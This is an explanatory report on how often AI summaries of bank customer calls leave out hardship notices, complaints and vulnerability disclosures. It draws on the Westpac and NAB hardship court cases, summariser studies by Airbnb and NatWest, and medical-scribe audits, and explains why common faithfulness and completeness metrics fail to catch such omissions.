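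AI-drafted replies to patients' messages raise the same problem of time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In trials with real patients, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending, and the measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

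*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes how a clinician who heavily edits a poor draft loses the time the tool was meant to save, while one who sends it unedited may pass its errors on to the patient. Contact-centre agents face a similar choice, but anyone is less likely to correct the errors afterwards because customers don't normally see the case note, whereas patients read the message and can object to it.

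People may also check less because they trust the software. ISACA's *When Computer Says No* defines automation bias as a tendency to disregard contradictory information or not search for it. When a summary omits something, the failure to search causes the harm, because the summary contains nothing contradictory to disregard.

Automation bias can persist even when the tool helps overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI assistance, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. AI notes might leave a company better informed than hurried human notes did and still cause people to miss things they would otherwise have caught. The clinicians had the scan in front of them, while a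 colleague reading a case note usually doesn't have the call itself to check.

BrainFacts also reports a separate experiment on hiring, in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help. This is only one experiment, and choosing a job candidate differs from reading a note. Still, a bank that relies on telling agents they remain responsible for decisions should test whether this makes them check more.

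Bank leaders and industry observers fear that inattentive workers will miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time, according to *Another potential AI problem*, a June article in American Banker (Crosman, 2026). Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells compliance software, surveyed 230 banking professionals in April, and 34% of respondents named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their institution's AI safety framework. These opinions don't establish how many errors reviewers miss.

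The concern is still plausible, and better summaries could make it worse. A reviewer who finds a serious omission in one note out of ten has a reason to stay alert, but if the rate fell to one in five hundred, the same reviewer might go days without finding any.

### When hardship notices never reached the right team

Two Australian court cases show what can happen when a customer's notice doesn't reach the people who have to answer it. Neither case was about AI. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026) concerned hardship notices that customers submitted through an online form. A system called OneClick was supposed to pass each form through other software to Westpac's Customer Assist team, which decided the requests. Between October 2015 and June 2023, at least 1,013 forms either never reached the team or were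 not properly dealt with. Westpac failed to send a written decision on 277 of them within the legal time limit, or at all.

The causes were ordinary technical faults and staff mistakes. Network faults and a batching error kept some forms from reaching a shared drive, and a configuration error kept others from leaving it. The website accepted forms without a valid account number but didn't forward them. Formatting problems prevented some forms from loading in the collections systems. A reconciliation report meant to reveal missing forms listed some of them, but nobody raised these with the right teams.

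At least 61 times, Westpac turned down a customer for not providing enough information when the customer's form had provided it. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a poor summary, because an employee who sees only part of what a customer submitted may conclude that the customer never supplied the rest.

Westpac identified the first of the system failures on 31 January 2022, after a customer rang to ask about an application. By then it had received 16 complaints about unanswered notices, the earliest in September 2017, and some employees had known since at least December 2018 that forms were going missing. Senior management learned of the problem only in February 2022. Justice McEvoy found that the bank had been grossly negligent but had not acted deliberately or recklessly.

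Westpac sold at least 21 affected accounts to debt purchasers and recorded adverse repayment information on at least 22 customers' credit files. Ten customers became bankrupt or entered a formal debt agreement after sending their notices, although the judgment doesn't establish that a reply would have prevented this. The bank paid more than A$1.7 million in refunds and compensation, but the judge found that some of the harm was irreparable.

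Westpac argued that the number of affected customers was "extremely small", because it had received about 88,975 online notices over nearly the same period. The 277 unanswered notices were about 0.3% of that total, and the 1,013 affected forms about 1.1%. Justice McEvoy accepted that the proportion was small but gave it little weight, partly because the errors were random and could easily have affected more people. A bank should bear this in mind when it judges a summariser, because one that kept 99% of hardship notices would still lose 1%, close to the share of forms that Westpac's systems mishandled, although some of the lost notices might appear in other records.

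The court also held that the duty to answer continues after the deadline. Under a provision in force since March 2019, it lasts until the lender replies, and each further day without a reply is a separate contravention. A lender that discovers an old omission must therefore still answer the notice.

In the second case, according to ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship*, National Australia Bank (NAB) and its subsidiary AFSH Nominees failed to respond in time to 345 hardship applications between 2018 and 2023. Staff had wrongly used a "reject" button in the bank's system, so the customers got no response until after ASIC had gone to court.

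The court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million, and NAB and AFSH A$15.5 million between them. These sums don't show how large a penalty each lost notice attracts. Westpac's penalty also covered its failure to maintain and monitor adequate systems, and took account of ignored complaints and harm to customers. NAB and AFSH had agreed their penalties with the regulator, ASIC, on the basis that customers had suffered no ascertained loss. Westpac used the NAB figure to argue for a lower penalty, but Justice McEvoy held that a penalty in one case cannot dictate the penalty in another. The statutory maximum, which ASIC put at A$3,299 trillion for the unanswered notices, was too large to offer any meaningful guide.

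The Westpac case dealt only with written forms, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a spoken notice that an AI summary left out. One sentence in the judgment states that a hardship notice must be in writing, but section 72(1), which the judgment quotes in full, allows notice "orally or in writing". The sentence cites the subsection on the lender's reply, so the court probably meant that the reply must be in writing.

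An omission from a summary would also be harder to find than a lost form. Westpac could compare the forms customers had submitted with those that reached the team, and its reconciliation report detected some of the missing ones. A call with an omitted remark still produces a note, so comparing the number of calls with the number of notes wouldn't reveal the omission.

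## How often is important content left out, and why?

No published study appears to report how often AI summaries of customer calls leave out complaints, hardship notices or vulnerability disclosures. The closest figures either measure something broader, such as whether a summary covers the customer's problem, or come from medicine. They suggest that AI summaries leave out important content fairly often, and that notes written by busy staff can be worse.

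### Airbnb's support cases

Airbnb has published the fullest figures from customer service. Wu and colleagues had several systems summarise the same 1,200 randomly chosen support cases, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the summaries. Their truthfulness score, a measure of faithfulness, averages yes-or-no answers on whether the summary correctly represents the customer's issue, the agent's promises and the agent's other actions.

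| System | Truthfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, an openly available model, without tuning | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Mixtral tuned on support cases | 0.995 | 0.824 |
| The same model tuned further on agents' corrections | 0.996 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4o | 0.995 | 0.846 |
| Airbnb's tuned model adding notes as the case develops, without its filter | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| The same system with its filter | 0.996 | 0.868 |

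Truthfulness hardly varies, while completeness ranges from 0.585 to 0.901. On these scores, the systems differ mostly in what they leave out.

Completeness is the average score on three yes-or-no questions about the customer's issue, the agent's promises and the agent's solutions. A score of 0.842 therefore means that the judge answered "no" to about 16% of the questions, an average of 0.47 failures per summary. The share of summaries that failed at least one question could be anywhere from about 16%, if the failures were clustered in the same summaries, to 47%, if they were spread out.

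The question about the issue requires the judge to look for all key requests and concerns, and gives allergies as an example of an important detail, so the judge might notice if a note left out an illness. None of the three questions covers whether the customer complained, couldn't pay or was vulnerable. A note that recorded a late fee but left out the customer's anger could get full marks.

The score may also be too high, because the rule that gives full marks on promises when the summary mentions none also applies to solutions. Taken literally, the rule would give a perfect score to a summary that stated only the customer's issue. It isn't clear how often GPT-4o applied it that way.

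Wu and colleagues compared the judge's answers with an expert auditor's on 522 cases. On whether the summary covered the customer's issue, the judge agreed with the auditor 97.4% of the time, and a majority vote of human annotators over three passes agreed 95.9% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when most summaries are sound. The published precision and recall imply that the auditor found only about 27 summaries with an incomplete issue, of which the judge caught about 16 and the annotators about 17. On promises, the judge caught about 7 of 12 flawed summaries but also flagged about 11 sound ones. Its mistakes can therefore raise or lower the completeness score.

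Airbnb also had people compare AI notes with notes its agents had written. Averaged over English, French and Spanish, the AI notes scored 0.871 for completeness and the agents' notes scored 0.624. The AI notes scored higher in all three languages, and they were also more truthful, at about 0.90 against 0.80. That 0.90 is well below the truthfulness score of 0.996 in the table. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the graders were different and the model may have been an earlier version, but the choice of grader may partly explain the near-perfect score.

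This is good evidence that an AI summary can improve on the agent's note it replaces, but the two may leave out different things. An agent who has just spoken to a frightened customer might write "very upset, lost job" and forget the delivery date. That note would score worse than a summary that included the delivery date but left out the customer's distress and job loss.

### Other evidence from calls

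*Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) comes closer to giving an omission rate for phone calls. The researchers, who work at the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, had 20 models summarise 2,500 real calls from 12 industries. GPT-4o labelled each turn of the conversation and each claim in the summary by features such as topic, sentiment and urgency. The researchers then calculated what share of the labels in each transcript also appeared in its summary.

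Summaries kept 81% of the labels on average, and every model fell between 78% and 82%, although an LLM judge gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5. They kept 93% of the urgency labels and 83% of the sentiment labels, but only 77% of the topics and 54% of the types of identifying detail, such as a case number or a callback number.

The summaries may have lost more or less than 19% of what mattered. Some labels mark features that a good summary should drop, such as hesitations. GPT-4o also mislabels some turns; its labels matched human labels 93.7% of the time. The method misses some losses because it counts labels rather than individual remarks. If a customer voices three grievances that share a label and the summary keeps only one, the method doesn't count the other two as lost.

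*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a summariser that the bank NatWest built for more than 300 advisers, who hold about 12,000 conversations a month with customers. The paper gives no omission rate, but it reports that 94% of the summariser's output was factually consistent. In a sample of more than 300 summaries, advisers left 89% unedited and rewrote sentences with key information in only 1%.

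Gupta and colleagues treat these edits as a sign of quality. Edits can reveal errors an adviser notices, but an adviser who has forgotten a remark won't add it to the summary. In a separate exercise, 22 advisers rated more than 150 summaries on precision, coherence and whether they included all critical information, and gave 85% of them the top rating. The last criterion addresses omissions, but the team published only the combined result for all three.

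### What staff miss

Agents can only write down what they recognise, and ASIC's *Hardship, hard to get help* (2024), a review of ten large Australian home lenders, gives good evidence that staff often fail to recognise hardship notices.

At one lender, an internal customer advocate examined 20 randomly selected files of customers whom staff, mostly in collections, had put on ordinary repayment arrangements instead of hardship arrangements. The advocate found nine files with hardship notices or warning signs that the lender had not acted on. The lender's hardship team agreed that five of these contained a missed notice and thought the other four needed more consideration. The miss rate was therefore at least 25%, but the sample included only customers who had already struggled to pay and had not reached the hardship team, so the rate across all calls would be lower.

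Another borrower asked about a better rate or repayment option because things were "getting a bit out of control". The first agent transferred the call and the second offered to request a rate review, but neither asked whether the borrower could keep up the repayments. The lender recognised a hardship notice only two and a half months later, when the borrower rang again and the conversation turned to parental leave. Some lenders made such mistakes more likely by teaching staff, wrongly, that hardship had to be temporary or follow a life event such as illness.

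"Customer requested a rate review" would have been an accurate summary of that first call, whether a person or a model wrote it. A model might have done better by keeping the phrase "out of control", which could have led a colleague to ask the question that was missed.

Banks also differed widely in how many hardship notices they recorded, from 32 to 187 per billion dollars of home loans. ASIC accepts that the banks have different kinds of customers, but thinks some of the variation probably comes from how well each bank identifies notices. Most lenders checked a sample of calls for quality, but their checklists didn't always include whether the customer had given a hardship notice.

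Staff can learn to miss fewer hardship notices. *Hardship, not as hard to get help* (ASIC, 2025) reports that the ten lenders recorded 58% more hardship notices on home loans in the 18 months from January 2024 than in the previous 18 months. ASIC attributes the rise partly to the cost of living and greater public awareness, but also believes that lenders have become better at recognising notices after correcting their training materials and teaching staff what to listen for. A lender testing an AI summariser should therefore compare it with how well its staff perform now. ASIC also tested AI summaries in 2024, but it used written submissions and a model that is long out of date, so that trial is now mainly of historical interest.

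People who have time to write produce much better summaries than the agents at Airbnb. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries of long documents, including news and scientific texts, with summaries by five leading models. Annotators ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but thought two of the models wrote more coherently.

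The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources. This is consistent with Airbnb's result, because an AI note can easily be better than one typed between calls and still be worse than one by a careful writer. A bank that only checks whether AI notes are better than its old ones is setting a low standard.

### Medical notes

Research on AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, is further ahead. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products and examined the resulting 565 notes. No real patients took part. Most consultations came from existing research collections, some with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

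A model searched every note repeatedly for possible errors and kept 5,898 that it considered important. Two models then reviewed each one, told to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 errors, which affected 31.3% of the notes. At least one confirmed omission appeared in 15.4% of the notes. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status.

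The 15.4% figure is probably an underestimate, because the reviewers were much stricter about omissions than about fabrications. They confirmed 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, compared with 24.6% from the search for fabricated content. Whether a note should have included something is a matter of judgement, so a reviewer looking for a reason to reject a candidate can usually find one. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

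To find out how much the standard mattered, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review the candidates from 115 notes under two sets of instructions. Under the strict instructions, it found errors of some kind in 27.8% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it found them in 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, so a company that hears a low error rate from a supplier should ask what the reviewers counted as an error.

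Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in their own census. These percentages don't measure how often notes contain omissions, because they are shares of errors. If a product made one error in a hundred notes, and that error was an omission, omissions would be 100% of its errors. One study they cite, by Taylor and colleagues, does report the share of notes with omissions. Physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%, which is close to the census's 15.4%.

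It is uncertain how far this carries over to customer service. The software works in much the same way, turning a transcript and some instructions into a note for colleagues. The medical scribes left out some allergies and medication even though these are standard parts of a medical note. A job loss mentioned during a call about a new card has no standard place in the note, so it may be more likely to be left out. However, many customer calls are shorter and simpler than a consultation, which should reduce omissions. Roughly one medical note in six had an omission, which is a good reason for a bank to test its own system but not an estimate of that system's omission rate.

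### Why summaries lose content

Researchers have tested few of the suspected causes directly on customer contacts.

| Suspected cause | In customer contacts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that remove minor points | Shown | No direct test |
| Templates built around the reason for the call | Conjecture | Strong sign in medical notes |
| Length limits | Partly shown | Mixed evidence |
| Position in the conversation | Uneven coverage shown; harm is conjecture | Shown for documents and debates |
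| Softening | Conjecture for complaints | Shown for care records |
| Indirect phrasing | Shown for staff; conjecture for models | No direct test |
| Transcription errors | Conjecture | Some signs in medical notes |
| Training on human notes that already omit | Conjecture | Conjecture |

Wu and colleagues ran the same 1,200 cases with and without a filter that removes trivial bullet points. The filter shortened the notes by 26.5% on average and lowered completeness from 0.901 to 0.868. With the filter, the notes failed 13.2% of the completeness questions, a third more than the 9.9% they failed without it.

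Airbnb's overall score still rose, from 0.880 to 0.888, because brevity and completeness count equally toward it. A team that uses such a score to choose between systems can pick the one that omits more.

The filter was worst at recognising background about the customer's situation, which would include a job loss mentioned during a call to change an address. It labelled 63% of these bullets correctly, compared with 83% of bullets describing the customer's problem. Many of the mislabelled bullets will still have been kept, because the filter keeps a bullet under any of five useful labels.

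One of the three medical products repeatedly left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. For example, a doctor would say that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note would include the advice but not the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues confirmed 53 such omissions from 22 consultations. All of them came from this product, and they occurred in both of its note styles. Fox and colleagues attribute the pattern to the product's note format, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by changing the format.

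NatWest's prompt focuses on six themes that the bank chose in a workshop with its advisers: actions, hard facts, soft facts, queries and status, financial objectives, and portfolio position. "Soft facts" includes the client's personal situation, so an illness or a job loss could go there. Complaints have no theme of their own, so a model could reasonably put one under "queries and status", where it would look like a question the adviser had answered. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

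**Length limits.** NatWest allows 100 to 150 words to summarize a call of up to 15 minutes, which typically has a 1,100-word transcript. It allows 600 to 750 words for a call of more than an hour, which has a transcript of about 12,000 words. The summary is therefore about a seventh to an eleventh as long as the transcript for a short call, but only a sixteenth to a twentieth as long for a very long one. This leaves proportionally less room for passing remarks from long calls, though only about 1% of NatWest's calls last more than an hour.

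The bank also doesn't summarize transcripts of fewer than 50 words or calls under three minutes, because their summaries tended to be poor and contained more fabrications. But a customer can say "I've lost my job and I can't pay you" in a few seconds, and if the call is skipped, only the adviser can record it.

Shorter summaries don't always lose more. In the Observe.AI study, the two models that wrote the shortest summaries kept the fewest labels, but the model that wrote the longest also kept fewer than average. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the human writers' summaries were both shorter and more informative than the models'. A tight length limit seems to do the most harm when the system chooses badly what to keep.

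Where content appears in the input may affect whether a summary includes it. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) found that models often summarise the beginning and end of a long input more faithfully than the middle. It measured errors in what the summaries included, so it doesn't directly measure omissions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) is more relevant because debates are spoken and have many speakers. For every model in that study except GPT-5, the amount or quality of coverage speakers received depended on when they spoke. Summarising the debate in stages reduced the effect.

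Evidence from calls is less worrying. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that summaries drew on nearly every part of the call, though not in proportion to each part's length. Some unevenness is right, because greetings and identity checks deserve little space. Most of NatWest's transcripts are also shorter than the texts Wan and colleagues studied. Position probably matters more in summaries of case histories with many contacts, where a customer's first mention of hardship may come in the middle.

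A summary can soften a problem by describing it in words so mild that nobody acts on it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with care records for 617 older people in London. He made two versions of each record, differing only in the person's gender, and had models summarise both.

Google's Gemma model summarized the same records differently for men and women. One man's summary mentioned treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary of the same record with a woman's name referred only to "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken bone in his neck, while the woman's referred to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and about 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women.

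Rickman also searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 across all the models' summaries, so he concluded that the gap came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on the same records. Summarising therefore doesn't inevitably soften the content, and a company can't assume that two models of similar age will behave alike. Both were small models from 2024, and a newer or larger model might do better or worse.

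*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of summaries of life-story interviews, also found shifts related to race and gender, which were statistically significant but often small. It found the models less suitable for analysing men's emotional experience, so a bank shouldn't assume that women's remarks are always the ones at risk.

None of these studies tested whether summaries soften "complained" to "asked about". In a similar case from the medical census, a doctor told a patient to make urgent contact if they suddenly gained weight, but the note attached the warning to a routine booking. Models can also exaggerate, so a firm would need to check for both errors. In one example from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, the summary amplified a customer's negative feelings and toned down their satisfaction with the outcome.

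**Indirect phrasing.** ASIC's cases strongly suggest that people miss hardship when the customer doesn't name it. In one, a man with a casual job rang his lender's collections team in January because floods had kept him from working. He rang again in February after a week off sick, and in March because his roof still needed repairs. Each time he was worried about a single weekly repayment. Nobody at the lender mentioned the hardship team until May, and he reached it only in June, after explaining his situation four times in one day.

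A summary of any one of those calls might have looked unremarkable. The pattern was clearer across all of them, so a system that summarises each contact separately could miss it even if every summary was good.

Any claim that models miss indirect hardship notices as often as staff do is conjecture. Models may miss fewer, since they don't get tired and haven't been taught a lender's mistaken definition, unless it is in the prompt. NatWest's pilot gives a small reason for caution. Its summaries sometimes included the statement "No Financial Information Present" even though they contained the expected content, mainly when nobody in the conversation had mentioned a specific sum. Indirect hardship notices can also lack a sum, as in "There won't be anything for you on the 14th". The bank fixed the problem in its pilot by changing the prompt.

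**Transcription errors.** Nobody appears to have measured how many legally significant remarks are lost through speech recognition errors. One medical scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. It likely misheard the name, although Fox and colleagues didn't trace the cause. They also cite a simulation by Menz and colleagues in which adding video to the audio removed almost all omissions from medication histories. The system's input can therefore greatly affect what is left out, but a bank on the phone has only the audio.

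A model trained on agents' notes may learn to leave out grumbles if the agents habitually did so. Copying the method that Lin and colleagues used for hospital summaries carries this risk. Human notes are an imperfect standard in medicine too. In their companion study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies in all 98 clinician notes they audited.

Airbnb's results complicate this explanation. Tuning Mixtral on support cases raised its completeness score from 0.585 to 0.824, and further tuning on agents' corrections raised it to 0.842, even though the agents' own notes scored only 0.624. Before using the corrections, Wu and colleagues checked them, used a stronger model to rewrite the poor ones, and kept only those that clearly improved the note. Human input can evidently make a model's notes more complete if someone controls the quality of that input. But Airbnb's completeness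 questions don't cover complaints, so a model could have learned to omit complaints without lowering its score.

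## What do faithfulness scores miss?

Faithfulness scores miss most omissions because they check only what the summary contains. Summary A omits all four of the customer's legally significant remarks and still gets a perfect score. Completeness scores fall when facts are missing, but they can be higher for a note that omits a hardship notice than for one that includes it.

### Scoring the three summaries

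Each measure is a simple fraction.

faithfulness = claims the conversation supports ÷ claims the summary makes

completeness = relevant facts the summary keeps ÷ relevant facts in the conversation

critical recall = legally significant remarks the summary keeps ÷ legally significant remarks in the conversation

If all twelve facts in the invented call count as relevant, the scores are as follows.

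| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 | 8/12 ≈ 0.67 | 11/12 ≈ 0.92 |
| Critical recall | 0/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

A and B tie on the two usual scores, although only B led a colleague to act. C scores higher than B on completeness, even though C left out the hardship notice and B left out only routine details. Critical recall is the only one of the three scores that ranks B first and A last.

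The tie between A and B depends on which facts count as relevant. If the bank decided that the next colleague doesn't need the four facts missing from B, such as the identity check, completeness would be 4/8 for A, 8/8 for B and 7/8 for C, the same order as critical recall. A well-chosen list of relevant facts can therefore fix much of the problem in a short call. But in a longer call with 40 relevant facts, omitting the hardship notice would lower completeness by only 1/40, or 0.025.

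Critical recall should be averaged only over calls that contain a legally significant remark, because most calls may contain none. If 95 calls in 100 have none and the company scores each of them as 1.0, a summariser that drops every such remark in the other five will still average 0.95.

Leaving a claim out of a summary can raise its faithfulness score. A note with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.90. Removing the unsupported claim raises the score to 1.0. Removing a supported claim lowers it to 8/9, or about 0.89, whether that claim was about the delivery time or the lost job. A note containing only "Customer phoned about her card" scores 1.0, although it omits both.

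### How the common scores work

An omission can lower a score only if something other than the summary determines what to check.

| Score | Where the list of things to check comes from | Can an omission lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | Usually a person's summary of the same text | Yes, if that person included the fact |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | A person's summary, or the transcript | Yes, but often hardly at all |
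| Entailment | Usually the summary | Not in its usual form |
| Question answering | Whichever text supplies the questions | Only if the conversation supplies them |
| Single claims (FActScore) | The summary | Hardly ever |
| Overall rating by an LLM judge | The judge's instructions | Yes, if the judge notices |
| Checklist marked by an LLM judge | A list of key facts | Yes, if the fact is on the list |

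ROUGE, which dates from 2004, counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Suppose the reference is Summary B, which has 80 words. A copy of B without the sentence about the lost job shares 70 of them, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 70/80, or 0.875. A copy without the last sentence, about the address and the new card, shares 61 and scores 0.76. Omitting the routine sentence lowers the score almost twice as much because that sentence is longer. If the person who wrote the reference had forgotten the lost job, a summary that omitted it would not score any lower.

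BERTScore (2019) turns each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "unemployed" can match "jobless". Airbnb had no reference summaries, so Wu and colleagues compared each summary with the whole conversation. Tuning their model on support cases made its summaries much more complete, but their BERTScore stayed at 0.565. Wu and colleagues use the metric only as a supplementary reference. BERTScore and ROUGE are now mainly of historical interest or used as baselines.

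An entailment model judges whether a text supports a statement. To check a summary of a long document, software can split the document into parts, compare each sentence of the summary with every part, keep each sentence's best score, and average those scores. Wan and colleagues recommend this method after testing it with GPT-4o and with MiniCheck, a model built for such checks. Only the summary's sentences are scored, so if a customer mentions losing her job in the third part of a call and the summary leaves it out, the omission doesn't change the average.

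Wan and colleagues deliberately excluded coverage so they could measure how accurately summaries described each document separately from how much they drew on it. That was sensible for their study, but a bank needs to know both. Their checkers also weren't especially reliable on faithfulness. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was about 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better.

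The same technique can measure omissions if the check runs in the other direction. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, extract facts from the source texts, discard the irrelevant ones and test whether the answer supports each remaining fact. The score is the share of these facts that the answer supports. This takes many comparisons, because the software also compares the source facts with one another to find duplicates. For the twelve facts of the invented call and a note of eight claims, it would need 2 × 8 × 12 + 12 × 11 = 324 comparisons.

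Question-answering scores such as QAGS (2020) and QAFactEval (2022) generate questions from one text, answer them from another and compare the answers. Questions generated from Summary A will be about the balance and the new card. Questions generated from the conversation might include "Can she make the next payment?", which would lower the score because Summary A doesn't contain the answer. Dejl and colleagues also built a score of this kind, which takes questions from both texts and removes those that a model classifies as irrelevant to the user's request. In a call that began with a request for a balance, that step could remove a question about her job.

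Another method was to ask a language model to list what an answer covered and what it missed. In a manual check of 50 samples, the lists were fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for question answering and 48% for entailment. The samples were answers to factual questions, so these percentages may not hold for customer calls.

FActScore (2023) splits a text into single claims and checks each against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims the source supports, which is the definition of faithfulness used here. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how the score changes when a model removes the most important information from an answer. For questions with a single answer, the average FActScore barely changed, going from 82.58 to 82.75. It fell to 76.63 when the model replaced that information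 with something false.

SAFE, a later method that also splits text into claims, adds a measure of recall. It divides the number of supported facts by a target number and caps the result at 1. With a target of eight, Summary A would score 1 on recall, because the measure depends on how many supported facts the summary contains, regardless of which ones.

### Overall ratings and checklists

An LLM judge can also rate the summary as a whole. G-Eval (2023), for example, has a model such as GPT-4 score qualities like relevance and coherence. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared several scores with human judgements of completeness on news summaries. For individual summaries, G-Eval's correlation with the human judgements was 0.314, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.484 for ROUGE-1. For ranking whole systems, G-Eval's correlation was much higher, at 0.908 compared with 0.516.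 An overall rating might therefore help a bank choose between two suppliers but be a poor way to find the individual summaries that left something out.

G-Eval has no completeness score, so Song and colleagues had to substitute its other ratings. Their own method, FineSurE, also did better than versions of G-Eval they had adapted to measure completeness. FineSurE gives the judge a list of key facts and asks whether the summary contains each one, and it separately checks each sentence for errors. Its completeness scores had a correlation of 0.688 with human judgements when people wrote the list, but 0.571 when GPT-4 wrote it. The quality of the list matters, and if a bank lets a model write it, a hardship notice could be missing from both the list and the summary.

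Evaluation teams in 2025 and 2026 use both checklists and claim-by-claim checks. Airbnb's completeness score is a checklist of three questions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) is much more detailed, using about 15 checks per question to test long answers to everyday questions about photographs. The best of the 14 models tested missed 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect most of its failures.

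### What an average can hide

Airbnb's overall score is the unweighted average of completeness, truthfulness and conciseness. Conciseness is 1 minus the ratio of summary length to conversation length. When the filter for trivial points removed content, completeness and truthfulness fell, but conciseness rose by 0.060, which was enough to raise the overall score.

The effect on the invented call is worse. Suppose the transcript has 400 words. Summary A has 38, and the other two summaries have 80 each. Airbnb counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, but this calculation uses words for simplicity.

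| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Truthfulness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conciseness | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Summary B ranks last, although it is the only one that kept every legally significant remark. Summary A ties with it on everything except length, so A ranks above B only because it is shorter, and would do so for a transcript of any length.

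### Giving important facts more weight

A company can give important facts more weight. If each routine fact counts once and each legally significant remark counts w times, Summary B scores 4 + 4w and Summary C scores 8 + 3w, so B scores higher only when w is greater than 4. Below that, the four routine facts that B omitted outweigh the hardship notice that C omitted.

Chen and colleagues group facts into tiers instead. Facts that a correct answer must contain make up 60% of the score, facts that improve the answer make up 30%, and background facts make up 10%. These shares are fixed, so a long list of minor facts can't outweigh a few important ones. A bank might put the four legally significant remarks in the top tier, facts 5 to 8 in the middle and facts 1 to 4 at the bottom. B would then score 0.90, C 0.85 and A 0.40.

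The order is right, but 0.85 still looks high for a note that omits a hardship notice. The result also depends on how the bank sorts the routine facts into tiers. If it put all eight in the middle tier and divided the unused 10% proportionally between the other two tiers, B and C would tie at 0.83.

The score also penalises a contradiction more than an omission. If a summary keeps three of the four remarks and leaves out the fourth, its top-tier score is 3/4. If it gets the fourth remark wrong instead, the contradiction subtracts 2 from the numerator and adds 2 to the denominator, so the score is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. The heavier penalty is reasonable if the summary invents a promise to pay on 14 May. But it also favours leaving out anything uncertain, even a remark that might have prompted a colleague to check the recording. Giving half marks for partly correct content reduces this effect.

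A blended score can also hide which system leaves out more. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 38.6% of the checks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 30.5%, yet Opus scored higher overall, 53.1 to 51.8. Opus contradicted fewer facts and did better on the most important tier, so its higher rank may be fair. A company that cared mainly about omissions would still want the separate figures.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Chen and colleagues set theirs so that covering all the essential facts and nothing else would earn roughly a pass. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses an LLM judge to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. It rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them into a weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts covered divided by the total weight of all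 the facts.

This weighting could backfire on a customer call. A judge that took the call to be about a new card might rate the delivery time 5 on both qualities and the lost job 2 and 3. If the two ratings count equally, the delivery time would have a weight of 2 and the lost job only 0.75. The weighted score would then be less sensitive than an unweighted one to the omission of the lost job.

Wanner and colleagues leave open where weights should come from and suggest that they may depend on the topic. A bank has an easier starting point because the law already singles out certain remarks. But it doesn't specify whether a hardship notice should count five or fifty times as much as an order for a new card, and graders may disagree on this as much as the two leading models did in the medical test by Fox and colleagues.

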